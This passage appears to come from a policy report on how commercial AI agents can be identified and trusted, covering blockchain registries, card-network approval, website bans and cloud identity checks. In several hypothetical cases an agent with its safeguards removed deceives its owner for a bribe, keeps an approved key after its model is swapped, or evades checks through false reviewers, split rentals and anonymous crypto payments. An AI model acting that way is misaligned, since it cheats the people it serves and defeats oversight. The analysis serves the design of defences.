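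The escrow's records are also hard to connect to an agent's reputation, because the escrow pays agents at addresses that don't match the payment addresses in the identity registry. An outsider therefore can't tell which registered agent completed a job.

The researchers also recommend replacing the plain average with a median, giving each label a fixed scale, and limiting the total influence of reviewers who share a funder. That limit would carry the method's errors into live scores. If a large exchange funded many genuine reviewers, for example, their combined opinions might count as one person's.

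### The validation registry and later revisions

Customers can rate only what they notice, so the validation registry is meant to add independent checks. A validator might rerun the agent's computation, verify a mathematical proof that the agent ran it correctly, or check signed evidence from the agent's hardware. It would then post a result between 0 and 100.

A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread described one way to pay for such checks. The worker posts a deposit and returns a result, which anyone may dispute during a set period. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which the system can check with little computing, and the loser forfeits its deposit. This could catch an agent that did not run the program it promised. It would not reveal an invented telephone number, since a program can run correctly and still produce a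 false one.

In Ethereum's later draft, the agent's owner requests the check and names the validator, so the owner could choose a lenient one. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, would replace the single validator with a network of independent ones, because a single validator can take a bribe from an attacker or collude with the agent.

According to the latest accounts, none of this was in use. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), last updated on 26 April, lists the validation registry as running only on test networks while a working group decides how to handle evidence from secure hardware. The latest version of *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* still describes the registry's launch as pending.

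The rest of the standard changed a good deal before launch. Ethereum's later draft limited ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 100, and a customer could rate an agent only with the agent's signed permission. The live version dropped both rules. People who never hired an agent can now rate it, including rivals who want to damage it and people on a stolen client list. But under the permission rule, an agent could refuse permission to customers it expected to complain and still authorise its own false reviewers. The researchers have sent their findings to the Ethereum team, but their remedies are still proposals for a future revision.

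### Limiting what strangers can take

Zhang and colleagues accept that false identities will exist, so their payment system, AgentValve, limits how much money honest buyers can lose to them. Each agent sets a limit, in money, on how much it trusts certain others. If a firm trusts an auditor for $10 and the auditor trusts a data-cleaning agent for $10, the firm can pay that agent up to $10 through the auditor. A smart contract blocks any payment that exceeds the unused trust on the routes between buyer and seller.

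Suppose A and C are honest, and B is a cheat who controls four false identities. Only two links lead from the honest agents to B's group, each with a capacity of 10. Every payment from an honest agent to the group has to cross one of those links, so honest buyers can never have more than 20 at risk at once. B can create 10,000 more identities and have them trust each other for 1,000 apiece, but the limit remains 20 because none of the new links starts from an honest agent.

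When the contract accepts a payment, it reserves that amount of trust on every link along the route. The buyer's feedback determines what happens next.

- After a good review, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, equal to the payment.
- After a bad review, it permanently deletes the reserved trust.
- After a neutral review, or none by the deadline, it releases the trust and changes nothing else.

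B's false reviewers can praise B as often as they like, but their reviews only add links within B's own group. If B cheats honest buyers out of 20 and they all complain in time, both links into the group disappear.

The system needs a starting point that everyone can trust, so it gives the first links to a set of agents called TrustRoots, which are assumed to be honest. A corrupt TrustRoot could open large links to a cheat, raising the limit on losses accordingly. Someone also has to choose the TrustRoots, which brings back some of the central control that ERC-8004 was designed to avoid.

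A new seller that pays a non-refundable fee of $20 receives $20 of trust from a TrustRoot, which sets a budget for these grants in advance. A cheat who immediately steals $20 only recovers the fee, and extra identities don't help because each has to pay for its own trust. An honest newcomer also has to earn back the $20 from later sales, like the newcomer in Shapiro's model. A new buyer pays no entry fee and can make a first purchase through a TrustRoot that already trusts the seller.

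A dishonest seller can still build up trust over time and abuse it later. If honest buyers leave good reviews on $1,000 of work, they add $1,000 of trust links to the seller. AgentValve ensures that this trust comes from real sales to honest buyers.

The limit applies to the money at risk at any one time, not to total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't discover a fraud before the deadline, the contract releases the trust and the cheat can use it again. The data-cleaning agent that invents telephone numbers could defraud one customer after another this way. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to discover fraud, but it also keeps honest sellers' trust locked for longer.

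Dishonest buyers can also leave false complaints that delete trust between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues prove that if routes can have at most six links, a dishonest buyer can destroy no more than $5 of trust for each dollar it has paid to honest sellers. The attack may cost less than those payments suggest, because the buyer received services for them and a seller may have refunded some.

AgentValve is a prototype, and today's market may be too thinly connected for it. To test it, Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from past Ethereum payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents, optimistically assuming that every buyer was satisfied. Among the network's 1,055 owners, fewer than 2% of the possible pairings of buyer and seller had a route between them. Of 100 test payments between owners with a route, the system accepted at most half, and 44 were too large for any combination of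 routes. In denser artificial networks with suitable settings, it accepted nearly all payments. More links from TrustRoots would help in a young market, but they would also make buyers depend more on the TrustRoots.

The simplest payments would cost about 4 to 21 cents in fees, which is a lot for a job worth less than a dollar.

AgentValve also protects only the buyer's money. When a buyer leaves a good review for an unlawful job, the contract gives the stripped agent a new trust link. The victims can't delete that link, because the contract accepts feedback only from the buyer and the seller.

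## Card networks and websites that check agents

ERC-8004 lets any operator register, and customers have to decide for themselves whom to believe. But card networks and large websites can turn an agent away. Visa can leave an agent off a list of approved agents, and an airline can cancel a ticket the agent bought. An honest operator could therefore gain much more from the approval of card networks and large websites than from a good rating on a blockchain, if dishonest operators can't get that approval too.

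Payment companies call their checks "know your agent", after the "know your customer" rules that require banks to establish who their clients are. Gordon (2026) reports in *‘Know your agent’* that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, listed the basic questions at a conference in September 2026 as who the agent is, who owns it and who authorised it. Satisfactory answers to these questions don't rule out cheating by the agent.

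### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, lets an agent prove to a website which operator it belongs to. The operator creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public one. A valid signature shows that the request came from a holder of the secret key and that nobody altered the signed parts in transit.

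The website still has to decide whether it trusts that operator, because anyone can create a pair of keys, including the operator of a stripped agent.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, adds an approval step in which Visa vets each agent, issues it a key and lists it in a register of trusted agents, according to Finextra's *The Role of Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol in Agentic Commerce*. The protocol is compatible with Web Bot Auth, according to Electronic Payments International's *Visa introduces framework*. Visa developed it with Cloudflare, which filters automated traffic for millions of websites.

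Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants that a valid signature shows a request to be authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The cryptography supports the first two claims, but whether the source is trustworthy depends on how well Visa chooses agents and how quickly it removes bad ones.

### One purchase from instruction to dispute

Suppose the owner of a small bakery tells a purchasing agent to buy a dough mixer for no more than $300.

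Google's Agent Payments Protocol is an open set of rules for how agents can pay with their users' authorisation, according to Ant International, one of its launch partners. Users give this authorisation in a mandate, a digitally signed record of what they allow. The bakery owner first signs a mandate that names the product and the limit. Mastercard has a system called Verifiable Intent. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, says in Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that merchants and card issuers need a consistent way to verify that an agent's actions reflect what its user wanted.

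The agent then visits a shop and signs its request with the key from Visa. The shop's software rebuilds the string of request details that the agent signed and checks the signature against it with the agent's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed detail. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, each signature works only once and only at one shop, so a criminal who intercepts the request can't send it again or use it at another shop.

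At checkout, the agent passes on the owner's details and payment information, which the shop can use to find an existing account or fill in its forms. The shop then charges the card.

| Step | Who signs or supplies it | What the other side can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to spend up to $300 on a mixer | The owner signs | The owner agreed to this purchase and this limit |
| Request to the shop | The agent signs | Visa has approved the agent, and the request is new and meant for this shop |
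| Name and account details | The agent passes them on | Whether the shop already knows this customer |
| Payment | The agent supplies the card details | Whether the owner's bank approves the charge |

These steps come from different systems, and a shop can use one without the others. A shop that checks only Visa's signature knows the agent is approved but hasn't seen the owner's signed limit.

The protocol doesn't move money, as Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained* points out. The shop uses its normal payment system, so the usual dispute rules apply. If the mixer never arrives, the owner can ask the bank to reverse the charge, and the shop normally bears the loss. If a thief used the owner's card, the bank or the shop bears the loss.

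A bad purchase is harder to resolve. Suppose the agent orders a mixer that is too small for the bakery. The owner authorised the agent, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. Unless the shop accepts returns, the owner must bear the cost or try to recover it from the agent's operator.

A signed mandate would help the owner if the agent spent $450, because it would prove that the agent had exceeded its limit. If the agent instead spent $290 on the wrong machine, the mandate would help the shop by proving that the owner had allowed a purchase at that price.

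### How a stripped agent could pass

Suppose one shop sells a mixer for $240 and another sells an equivalent one for $290. The second shop secretly pays the agent's operator $40 for every sale. The agent buys the $290 mixer and tells its owner that it was the best offer. The purchase passes every check, because Visa has approved the agent, the owner is a real customer, the price is under the limit, and the bank approves the charge. The owner has lost $50 and will probably never find out.

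The operator could use this scheme with a stripped agent. If the operator got Visa's approval with an intact model and later replaced that model, the agent could keep signing with the same key, because the signature covers the web request and not the model that produced it. Although the agent is cheating its user, the user's known identity and valid card make the agent look more trustworthy.

An operator still risks losing access to every shop that relies on Visa's list if Visa discovers a single fraud. If it registered a new agent under another name, that agent would have to go through vetting again, so starting over is harder than in an open registry. The penalty for fraud grows with the number of shops that refuse unlisted agents, and it is small while most shops serve any visitor who looks like a person with a valid card.

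Visa's protocol also covers only agents that buy. The two data-cleaning agents sell a service, so a customer can't use the protocol to check them before hiring one. But a seller that accepts cards needs an account with a payment company, which can close the account if too many customers dispute their charges. That risk could deter an operator from inventing telephone numbers if customers notice, but it won't stop the agent from cleaning a stolen client list, because a satisfied buyer has no reason to dispute the charge.

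### Pilots and plans in autumn 2026

At present, honest agents' purchases often look like fraud to payment systems. Lev Brodsky of FinteqHub, a European payment company, gives an example in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026). A purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a person using a website, is normal for an agent but resembles an automated attack. If banks' fraud filters recognised approved agents, they would refuse fewer of those agents' legitimate payments. This would directly reward holding the credential, and an operator could measure the reward in sales.

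Daly describes two trials but gives no fraud or approval rates for either. The first is a live pilot that moves real money. In it, Visa is working with BILL, which handles payments for buyers, and Billtrust, which handles them for suppliers. An agent starts payment of an invoice the buyer has approved, Billtrust authenticates the agent through Visa's protocol, and BILL then completes the payment.

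The second, between Hyundai Card and Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, is a proof of concept that has completed only its first phase. Hyundai Card's agent managed the company's euro account in Frankfurt and could request a currency exchange when the balance required it. An agent at Kinexys checked the other agent's identity and authority, compared the request with a mandate Hyundai Card had signed in advance, and then made the trade, referred the request to a person, or refused it.

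Both trials are easier than dealing with strangers because the companies know each other and the buyer or account holder decides beforehand what the agent may do. Daly thinks agents that choose suppliers and negotiate terms on their own are still a long way off. Brodsky expects payments by agents to depend on prior human approval until payment and anti-fraud systems widely include agent checks.

On 10 September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International announced that they would make their checks on agents compatible. Biometric Update reports that the plan would link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation and set shared certification requirements. The companies would also monitor identity and transaction signals after certification. This might expose an agent that uses stolen cards, but a bribe from a shop would be much harder to detect because the purchase itself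 would look normal.

Shared requirements could make it harder for a bad operator to move from one network to another, but the companies haven't promised to refuse operators that another company has refused. Each will keep its own approval and risk checks, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up*. The joint work is also at an early stage, and the announcement came without specifications, a governing body or a timetable, according to Vaughn (2026) in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*.

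Jiang-Ming Yang of Ant International told Biometric Update that he hopes the industry will later draw on agents' capabilities, behaviour and performance. That would be closer to a reputation system, since two approved agents could be treated differently based on their conduct.

| Arrangement | Status in November 2026 | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Open to merchants, with one live pilot for invoices | Whether Visa has approved the agent |
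| Hyundai Card and Kinexys | First phase of a proof of concept completed | The agent's identity, authority and signed mandate |
| Joint framework of Visa, Mastercard and Ant International | Announced, without specifications | Planned: a link to a responsible party, certification and monitoring |
| United's rule | In force since 11 November | Whether United has given written permission |
| Delta's policy | In use for certain bookings | Whether the tool has authenticated itself appropriately |

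### Websites that set their own rules

A website can still refuse an agent that a card network trusts. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned agents from searching, booking or buying anything on its website or app without its written permission. According to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*, the rule covers browser features as well as separate assistants, and it applies even when the customer watches the agent and approves each step. It also covers bookings that agents make through travel agencies. United says it will cancel without notice any booking that breaks the rule.

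United had not authorised any outside agent when it announced the policy, so the ban excluded honest, rule-following agents as well as stripped ones.

Enforcement may favour agents that hide what they are. United has not explained how it detects agents, and an agent that poses as a person is harder to block than one that identifies itself. If United catches only the agents that identify themselves, operators will learn to disguise theirs.

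Delta lets properly authenticated AI tools complete certain bookings but makes customers responsible for authorising what the tools do on their behalf, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, says the airline can recognise agents when they arrive. He told an interviewer named Lisa, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is", as Shaikh reports in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*. Delta therefore relies on its knowledge of the customer and limits the agent to tasks Delta believes the customer wants.

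Making customers responsible gives them a reason to choose their agents carefully, but they may lack the information to do so. A traveller can see that an agent booked the wrong date, but not that it ignored a cheaper flight because its operator was offered a commission by another airline's agent. The operator could prevent this most easily, but under Delta's policy it doesn't bear the loss unless the customer has a separate claim against it.

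Other companies fall between these two. Southwest lets customers search for flights in ChatGPT and pay on its own website. American allows some AI tools to help with purchases but monitors automated traffic and blocks it when necessary. eBay requires permission for agents that buy on a user's behalf. JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from acting in customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*.

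### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports Amazon's claims that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an agent and broke Amazon's terms of use. Amazon accused Perplexity of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

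Customers had asked Perplexity's assistant to use their Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal district court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if it had the customers' permission. The court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals ruling on how the anti-hacking law applies to such agents. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Based on this design, the judges concluded that the customer, with help from Perplexity's tool, was the one accessing Amazon.

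The court limited its decision to the facts of the case, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. Its reasoning fits an assistant that waits for a customer's instructions, but may not fit an agent that runs for weeks on a company's server and decides for itself which accounts to open.

The decision also doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. Amazon can still block them by technical means and can argue that customers who use them have broken its terms. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an assistant Meta had introduced earlier that month. Shoppers who use Muse now see warnings that they are violating Amazon's conditions. Those conditions bind the shopper and not Meta, as Search Engine Journal points out, so Amazon's contractual claim is against its own customers.

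Under30CEO's *Agentic Commerce Fight* reports that the court refused on 10 September to rehear the Perplexity case. Amazon therefore has more reason to rely on blocking and contracts than on the anti-hacking law, at least against assistants like Perplexity's.

### Gatekeepers with agents of their own

One objection to letting websites decide is that many of them compete with the agents they judge. Amazon blocks other companies' shopping agents while offering two of its own, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said, "I don't want to create another middleman." In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt sees United's ban on bookings by AI agents as an attempt to avoid an intermediary that could become more powerful than search engines and online travel agencies. These commercial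 reasons for refusing an agent apply even if the agent never breaks a rule.

A gatekeeper with such motives weakens the incentive to be trustworthy. An operator will pay for audits and careful checking if they get its agent access to a website, but it has little reason to if the website will refuse every rival agent regardless.

Companies that restrict agents reply that the risks are real. United warns that an agent with a customer's password could expose private information, make unwanted purchases or spend the customer's air miles. Passengers must confirm at check-in that their bags contain no explosives, and United argues that an agent can't do this for them. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* mentions that Muse leaked a user's address online. Agents also cost websites money because they can run a great many flight searches, each of which uses an airline's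 systems.

Amazon says that Muse appears to store customers' login details, but Meta disputes the risk. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that, according to Meta, Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, and needs approval from a second AI system before it sends anything online. An independent audit could test those claims, but under Amazon's ban Meta would still need Amazon's consent, however safe Muse is.

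Amazon argues that asking for consent is normal. In The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), a spokesperson compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which usually need a business to opt in before they sell its products. Amazon also says its own agent identifies itself on other companies' websites and lets brands opt out. But opting out is weaker protection than opting in. Meta has to ask Amazon first, while Amazon's agent may already be buying the products of a brand that has never heard of it.

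Civil liberties groups have defended the user's right to choose a tool. EFF, a digital rights organisation, argued in the Perplexity case that users operate the assistant, so Perplexity doesn't access Amazon. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* explains that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. If a website could make a tool illegal merely by objecting to it, researchers and journalists who collect data from websites would also have reason to worry.

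Competition limits the gatekeepers to some extent. If many customers come to rely on agents, a shop that blocks agents will lose sales to shops that don't. The Business Times expects Amazon to lose little in the short term, since most people still use AI to research products rather than buy them.

Checks on agents can also help companies track people. In VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa executive Rubail Birwadker says that agents using Visa's protocol give merchants information they otherwise wouldn't, including who the customer is and what the agent intends to do. A shop that delivers a mixer will learn the buyer's name anyway, but users lose more privacy if their agents identify them while only comparing prices, because every shop the agents visit could then record what the user wanted and charge more next time.

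A shop could avoid this by asking for the agent's signature during browsing and the customer's details only at checkout. This seems possible because Visa's format separates the agent's intent from the data about the customer. Shops that profit from recognising customers early may not want to wait until checkout.

### How much business the checks control

Agents still make very few purchases. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026. According to Engadget, agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides, or about one in 635,000. Bastian says Delta sees only modest numbers of agents, and United has detected relatively few reservations by them. At Booking Holdings, traffic from language models produces less than 1% of room nights, and that probably includes bookings people made themselves after following a chatbot's link.

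The true numbers could be higher because companies can count only the agents they recognise. Even so, an operator that loses a card network's approval today loses access to a very small market. Gordon cites a McKinsey estimate that agents could orchestrate up to $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030. If spending came close to that, a network's approval and its power to withhold it would both be worth far more.

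### x402, a way to pay without an account

An operator whose agent can't pass a card network's checks can look for sellers that don't use cards. One alternative to cards is x402, a system from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets software pay over the web in stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. x402 is named after the web status code 402, "payment required".

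Suppose the stripped data-cleaning agent needs to look up a postcode.

1. It sends a request to an address database.
2. The database answers with code 402, a price of one cent and instructions for paying.
3. The agent signs a payment from its blockchain wallet and repeats the request.
4. The database, or a payment service working for it, checks the payment and records it on the blockchain.
5. The database sends the postcode.

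The agent needs no card, account or name, and no bank has to approve the payment. It can also earn money this way, so an operator that has lost its card account could still sell to the man with the stolen client list, who may also prefer to avoid banks.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found few x402 payments and tiny earnings among users of the ERC-8004 registry, which suggests that this trade was small in early 2026. The data end in May and cover only one registry, so x402's overall traffic could be much larger.

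Taking stablecoins instead of cards has drawbacks for a dishonest operator. A customer who pays in stablecoins usually can't ask a bank to reverse the charge, so a cautious customer has good reason to choose a seller that takes cards. The operator may also have to give its name when it converts the stablecoins to ordinary money, because many exchanges check their customers' identities.

A seller can still check who is paying when the payment goes through x402. Electronic Payments International reports that Visa is working with Coinbase to make its protocol compatible with x402. A database operator could then accept a one-cent stablecoin payment and still refuse any agent that lacks an approved signature. But the check would turn some customers away, and the operator may well decide against it when a postcode sells for one cent.

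## Identity checks for renting computing power

An operator that has lost its card account and takes stablecoins still needs a machine to run its agent. Many rent one from a cloud provider, which charges by the hour for use of its servers over the internet. Qu and colleagues named the host as one of the choke points for an agent that pays for its own upkeep. If providers rented only to customers they had identified, the operator of a stripped agent would have more to lose from being caught.

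### Two proposals for identifying customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud providers to identify their largest AI customers, as banks already identify their own customers. A provider would add up each customer's use of AI chips. Before the total reached a set threshold, the provider would have to verify the customer's company registration, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider would also ask what the computing was for, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government could order the provider to cut off a customer.

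Egan and Heim wanted to find the developers of the most powerful models and to close a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. They suggested starting the checks at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have passed that mark in 2023. They also wanted providers to confirm that each customer is a legal entity, so that an AI system couldn't rent machines on its own to run copies of itself.

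Their banking example includes a warning about enforcement. US banks largely ignored a duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, but so did evasion, as customers broke up their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), a rule proposed by the US Commerce Department in January, covered far more customers. It had no minimum account size and included free trials. US providers would have to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would have to verify these only for foreign customers and foreign owners, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained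 large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

The department's main reason for the checks was the identity reset, although it didn't use that term. Foreign attackers rent US servers, use them for theft or espionage, and quickly move to new ones. Their short-lived registrations make them hard to trace. Some commenters on an earlier draft doubted that the checks would work, because capable attackers know how to get around identity verification.

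### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The 2024 proposal appears never to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 names three planned actions by the bureau, none of them on customer identification. The statement covers only the most important plans, so the department may not have dropped the rule.

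In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that provided the legal basis for the training reports and reseller checks. The identity checks rest on a 2021 order and a declared national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the president has extended to 1 April 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

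A narrower rule is in force for renting advanced US chips through data centres in third countries. The bureau announced it in November 2026 in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

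Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes the supplier knew of such customers, unless the supplier resolves the doubt. The limit also applies to access through an intermediary and to linked data centres that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

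The bureau's authority to do this is open to question. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service. It had also supported a bill that would have given it that power, the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had still not passed it by November, and it was not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach to the annual defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

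None of these checks rewards trustworthy agents. The November rule depends on where a customer or its parent company is headquartered. It may prevent an honest company in Shanghai from renting a thousand chips, but it doesn't apply to an operator in Ohio who rents them to run stripped agents.

### What a provider can see

Suppose the two operators of data-cleaning agents each rent one processor from the same provider. The provider knows the account holder, the payment method, the internet addresses used to log in, the type of chip and the number of hours. Commenters told the bureau that providers usually require an email address and a payment method but differ in what else they collect. Even if the provider verified both names, its records of them would look alike, because both operators are real companies running the same kind of model on the same kind of chip.

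The provider usually can't see which model runs on the machine, whether anyone has removed its safeguards, or what the agent tells its customers. Egan and Heim explain that contracts and customers' expectations of privacy keep providers from looking. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware hides the customer's data even from the provider. Similar hardware can produce signed evidence of which software is running. A provider may not even know whether a customer is training a model or running one, although the chips' connections and network traffic patterns offer clues.

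A provider that runs the model itself and sells the answers learns more than one that only rents out machines, because it chooses the model and handles every request. The operator of a stripped agent can avoid this by renting a bare machine and uploading its own copy of the model.

An identity check becomes useful after something goes wrong. If client lists leak from the stripped agent's server, the police can trace its internet address to the provider and ask who rented it. The provider can close the account and refuse to open another for the same owner, but only if someone reports the harm.

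### What it costs to run an agent

Egan and Heim excluded running models from their proposal and based its threshold on what training requires. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. OpenAI designed its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an H100.

Suppose an H100 processor rents for $2 an hour, or about $1,460 for a month of continuous use. Suppose also that 20 agents can share a processor, since each agent spends much of its time waiting for files, websites and people. A thousand agents then need 50 processors.

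A reported deal in Indonesia gives a rough price for buying chips. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the deal at $100 million for about 2,300 Nvidia chips. If that sum covered the hardware, each chip and its share of the server cost about $43,500. An H100 would probably cost less, because the chips in the deal are newer and faster.

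| | Processors | Rent per month | Purchase price | Purchase price per month over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | $1,460 | $43,500 | $1,200 |
| A thousand agents, 20 to a processor | 50 | $73,000 | $2.2 million | $60,000 |
| A thousand agents, one processor each | 1,000 | $1.46 million | $43.5 million | $1.2 million |

An owner also pays for electricity, cooling and repairs, so owning a machine that is always busy costs about as much as renting one. If an agent works only two hours a day, renting a machine for it is far cheaper, at about $120 a month.

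At these prices, an operator with one processor would take more than 2,800 years to spend $50 million, the cost of training GPT-4, and the operator with 50 processors would take 57 years. The comparison is rough because the threshold is set in calculations, and newer chips do more of them per dollar. Still, neither operator would come near the threshold in the life of a business.

A thousand agents would also fall below the November rule's limit of 750 processors, even if that limit applied to every customer. They need at most 500 processors as long as each processor serves at least two agents. Larger models could push them over the limit. For example, if each processor serves 20 agents, a thousand agents need 50 processors, but a better model that needed 16 times as many for the same work would raise that to 800.

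Splitting an order is also easier for someone who runs models than for someone who trains them. Training needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and Egan and Heim expect providers to notice an order of that size because it usually involves negotiations with a sales team. Agents can work independently, so an operator could rent 50 processors through 50 accounts at a dozen providers and lose almost no performance.

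Providers could catch some of this by comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. The comparison would work only if the operator used the same details at each provider, and the companies would need assurance that sharing the information didn't break competition law.

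A much lower threshold would cover rentals of a single processor, but it would also require checks on students, hospitals and small firms. Egan and Heim warn that a scheme covering every AI model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. The 2024 proposal covered foreign customers that broadly but left US customers unverified.

### What a credential could be worth

Besides letting operators with a good credential open an account, cloud providers could give them scarce chips first, raise their limits without a long negotiation, or stop asking them to pay in advance. A provider might grant these benefits only to agents with a clean incident record, which would reward good conduct as well as proof of identity.

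Access to providers that check identities is worth no more than the extra cost of renting elsewhere. Suppose they all refuse an agent stripped of its credentials, and its operator finds another provider that charges 50% more. A single agent on its own processor then costs an extra $730 a month. In a fleet of a thousand agents, the increase is about $37 per agent. An operator that gains more than that from each agent will pay the increase and keep running the agents.

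An operator can buy a processor instead of renting one. No computing provider can then switch it off, though the operator's internet company could still disconnect it. Smaller models need only a good desktop computer.

A fraudster could also rent from a foreign provider. In the Indonesian deal, the operator bought the chips only after finding a customer for them, INF Tech, a Shanghai company that could not have bought them directly. The US has now restricted such arrangements for large Chinese customers, but a fraudster who wants one processor falls below the limit. The 2024 proposal also would not have covered the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. Some commenters warned the bureau that restrictions would drive foreign customers to providers based abroad.

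Owners of spare processors also rent them to strangers through online markets such as Akash. A customer can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet without giving a name. The machines may be less reliable, and the customer has to trust an unknown owner with their data, though someone sorting stolen client lists may not care much about that risk.

Finally, the operator can hide behind other people's names or newly registered companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to report their real owners would make this harder, but the Treasury dropped that requirement for domestic companies in March 2025.

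### Why large operations still need data centres

Supporters of identity checks can reply that all these ways of avoiding them are hard to use on a large scale. An operator can hide one processor in a spare room, but not a thousand, which need tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment, a great deal of electricity and staff to run them. Egan and Heim argue that most companies that develop or operate AI systems can't practically build their own data centres, and that most large cloud providers are American. Running 100,000 agents at 20 to a processor would take 5,000 processors, or $7.3 million a month in rent. Few sellers could fill an order that large, and any that could would notice it.

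The reply also holds abroad to some extent, because foreign data centres need US chips. The November rule uses this dependence to make them check who owns their customers, and a later rule could require other checks. Chip makers can also set conditions. Nvidia has said it will no longer sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

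This is a good reason to expect identity checks could restrain the largest operations, and would restrain them more if the best open-weight models keep growing. The argument is much weaker for a business like the data cleaner's, which can support itself with one processor. Many separate operators of that size could together do as much harm as one big fleet, without any of them placing an order large enough for a provider to notice.

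A large operator that passes the identity check can still run agents whose safeguards have been removed. A data centre could threaten to cut off thousands of these agents at once, but it would need reports of what they did or proof of which model they run.

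## Proving which model is behind a credential

Agent IDs, registry entries and card-network approvals all depend on a secret key, and a signature made with that key doesn't show which model wrote the message. An operator can keep the key and switch to a different model, or copy the key to any number of machines.

### A good record with a different model

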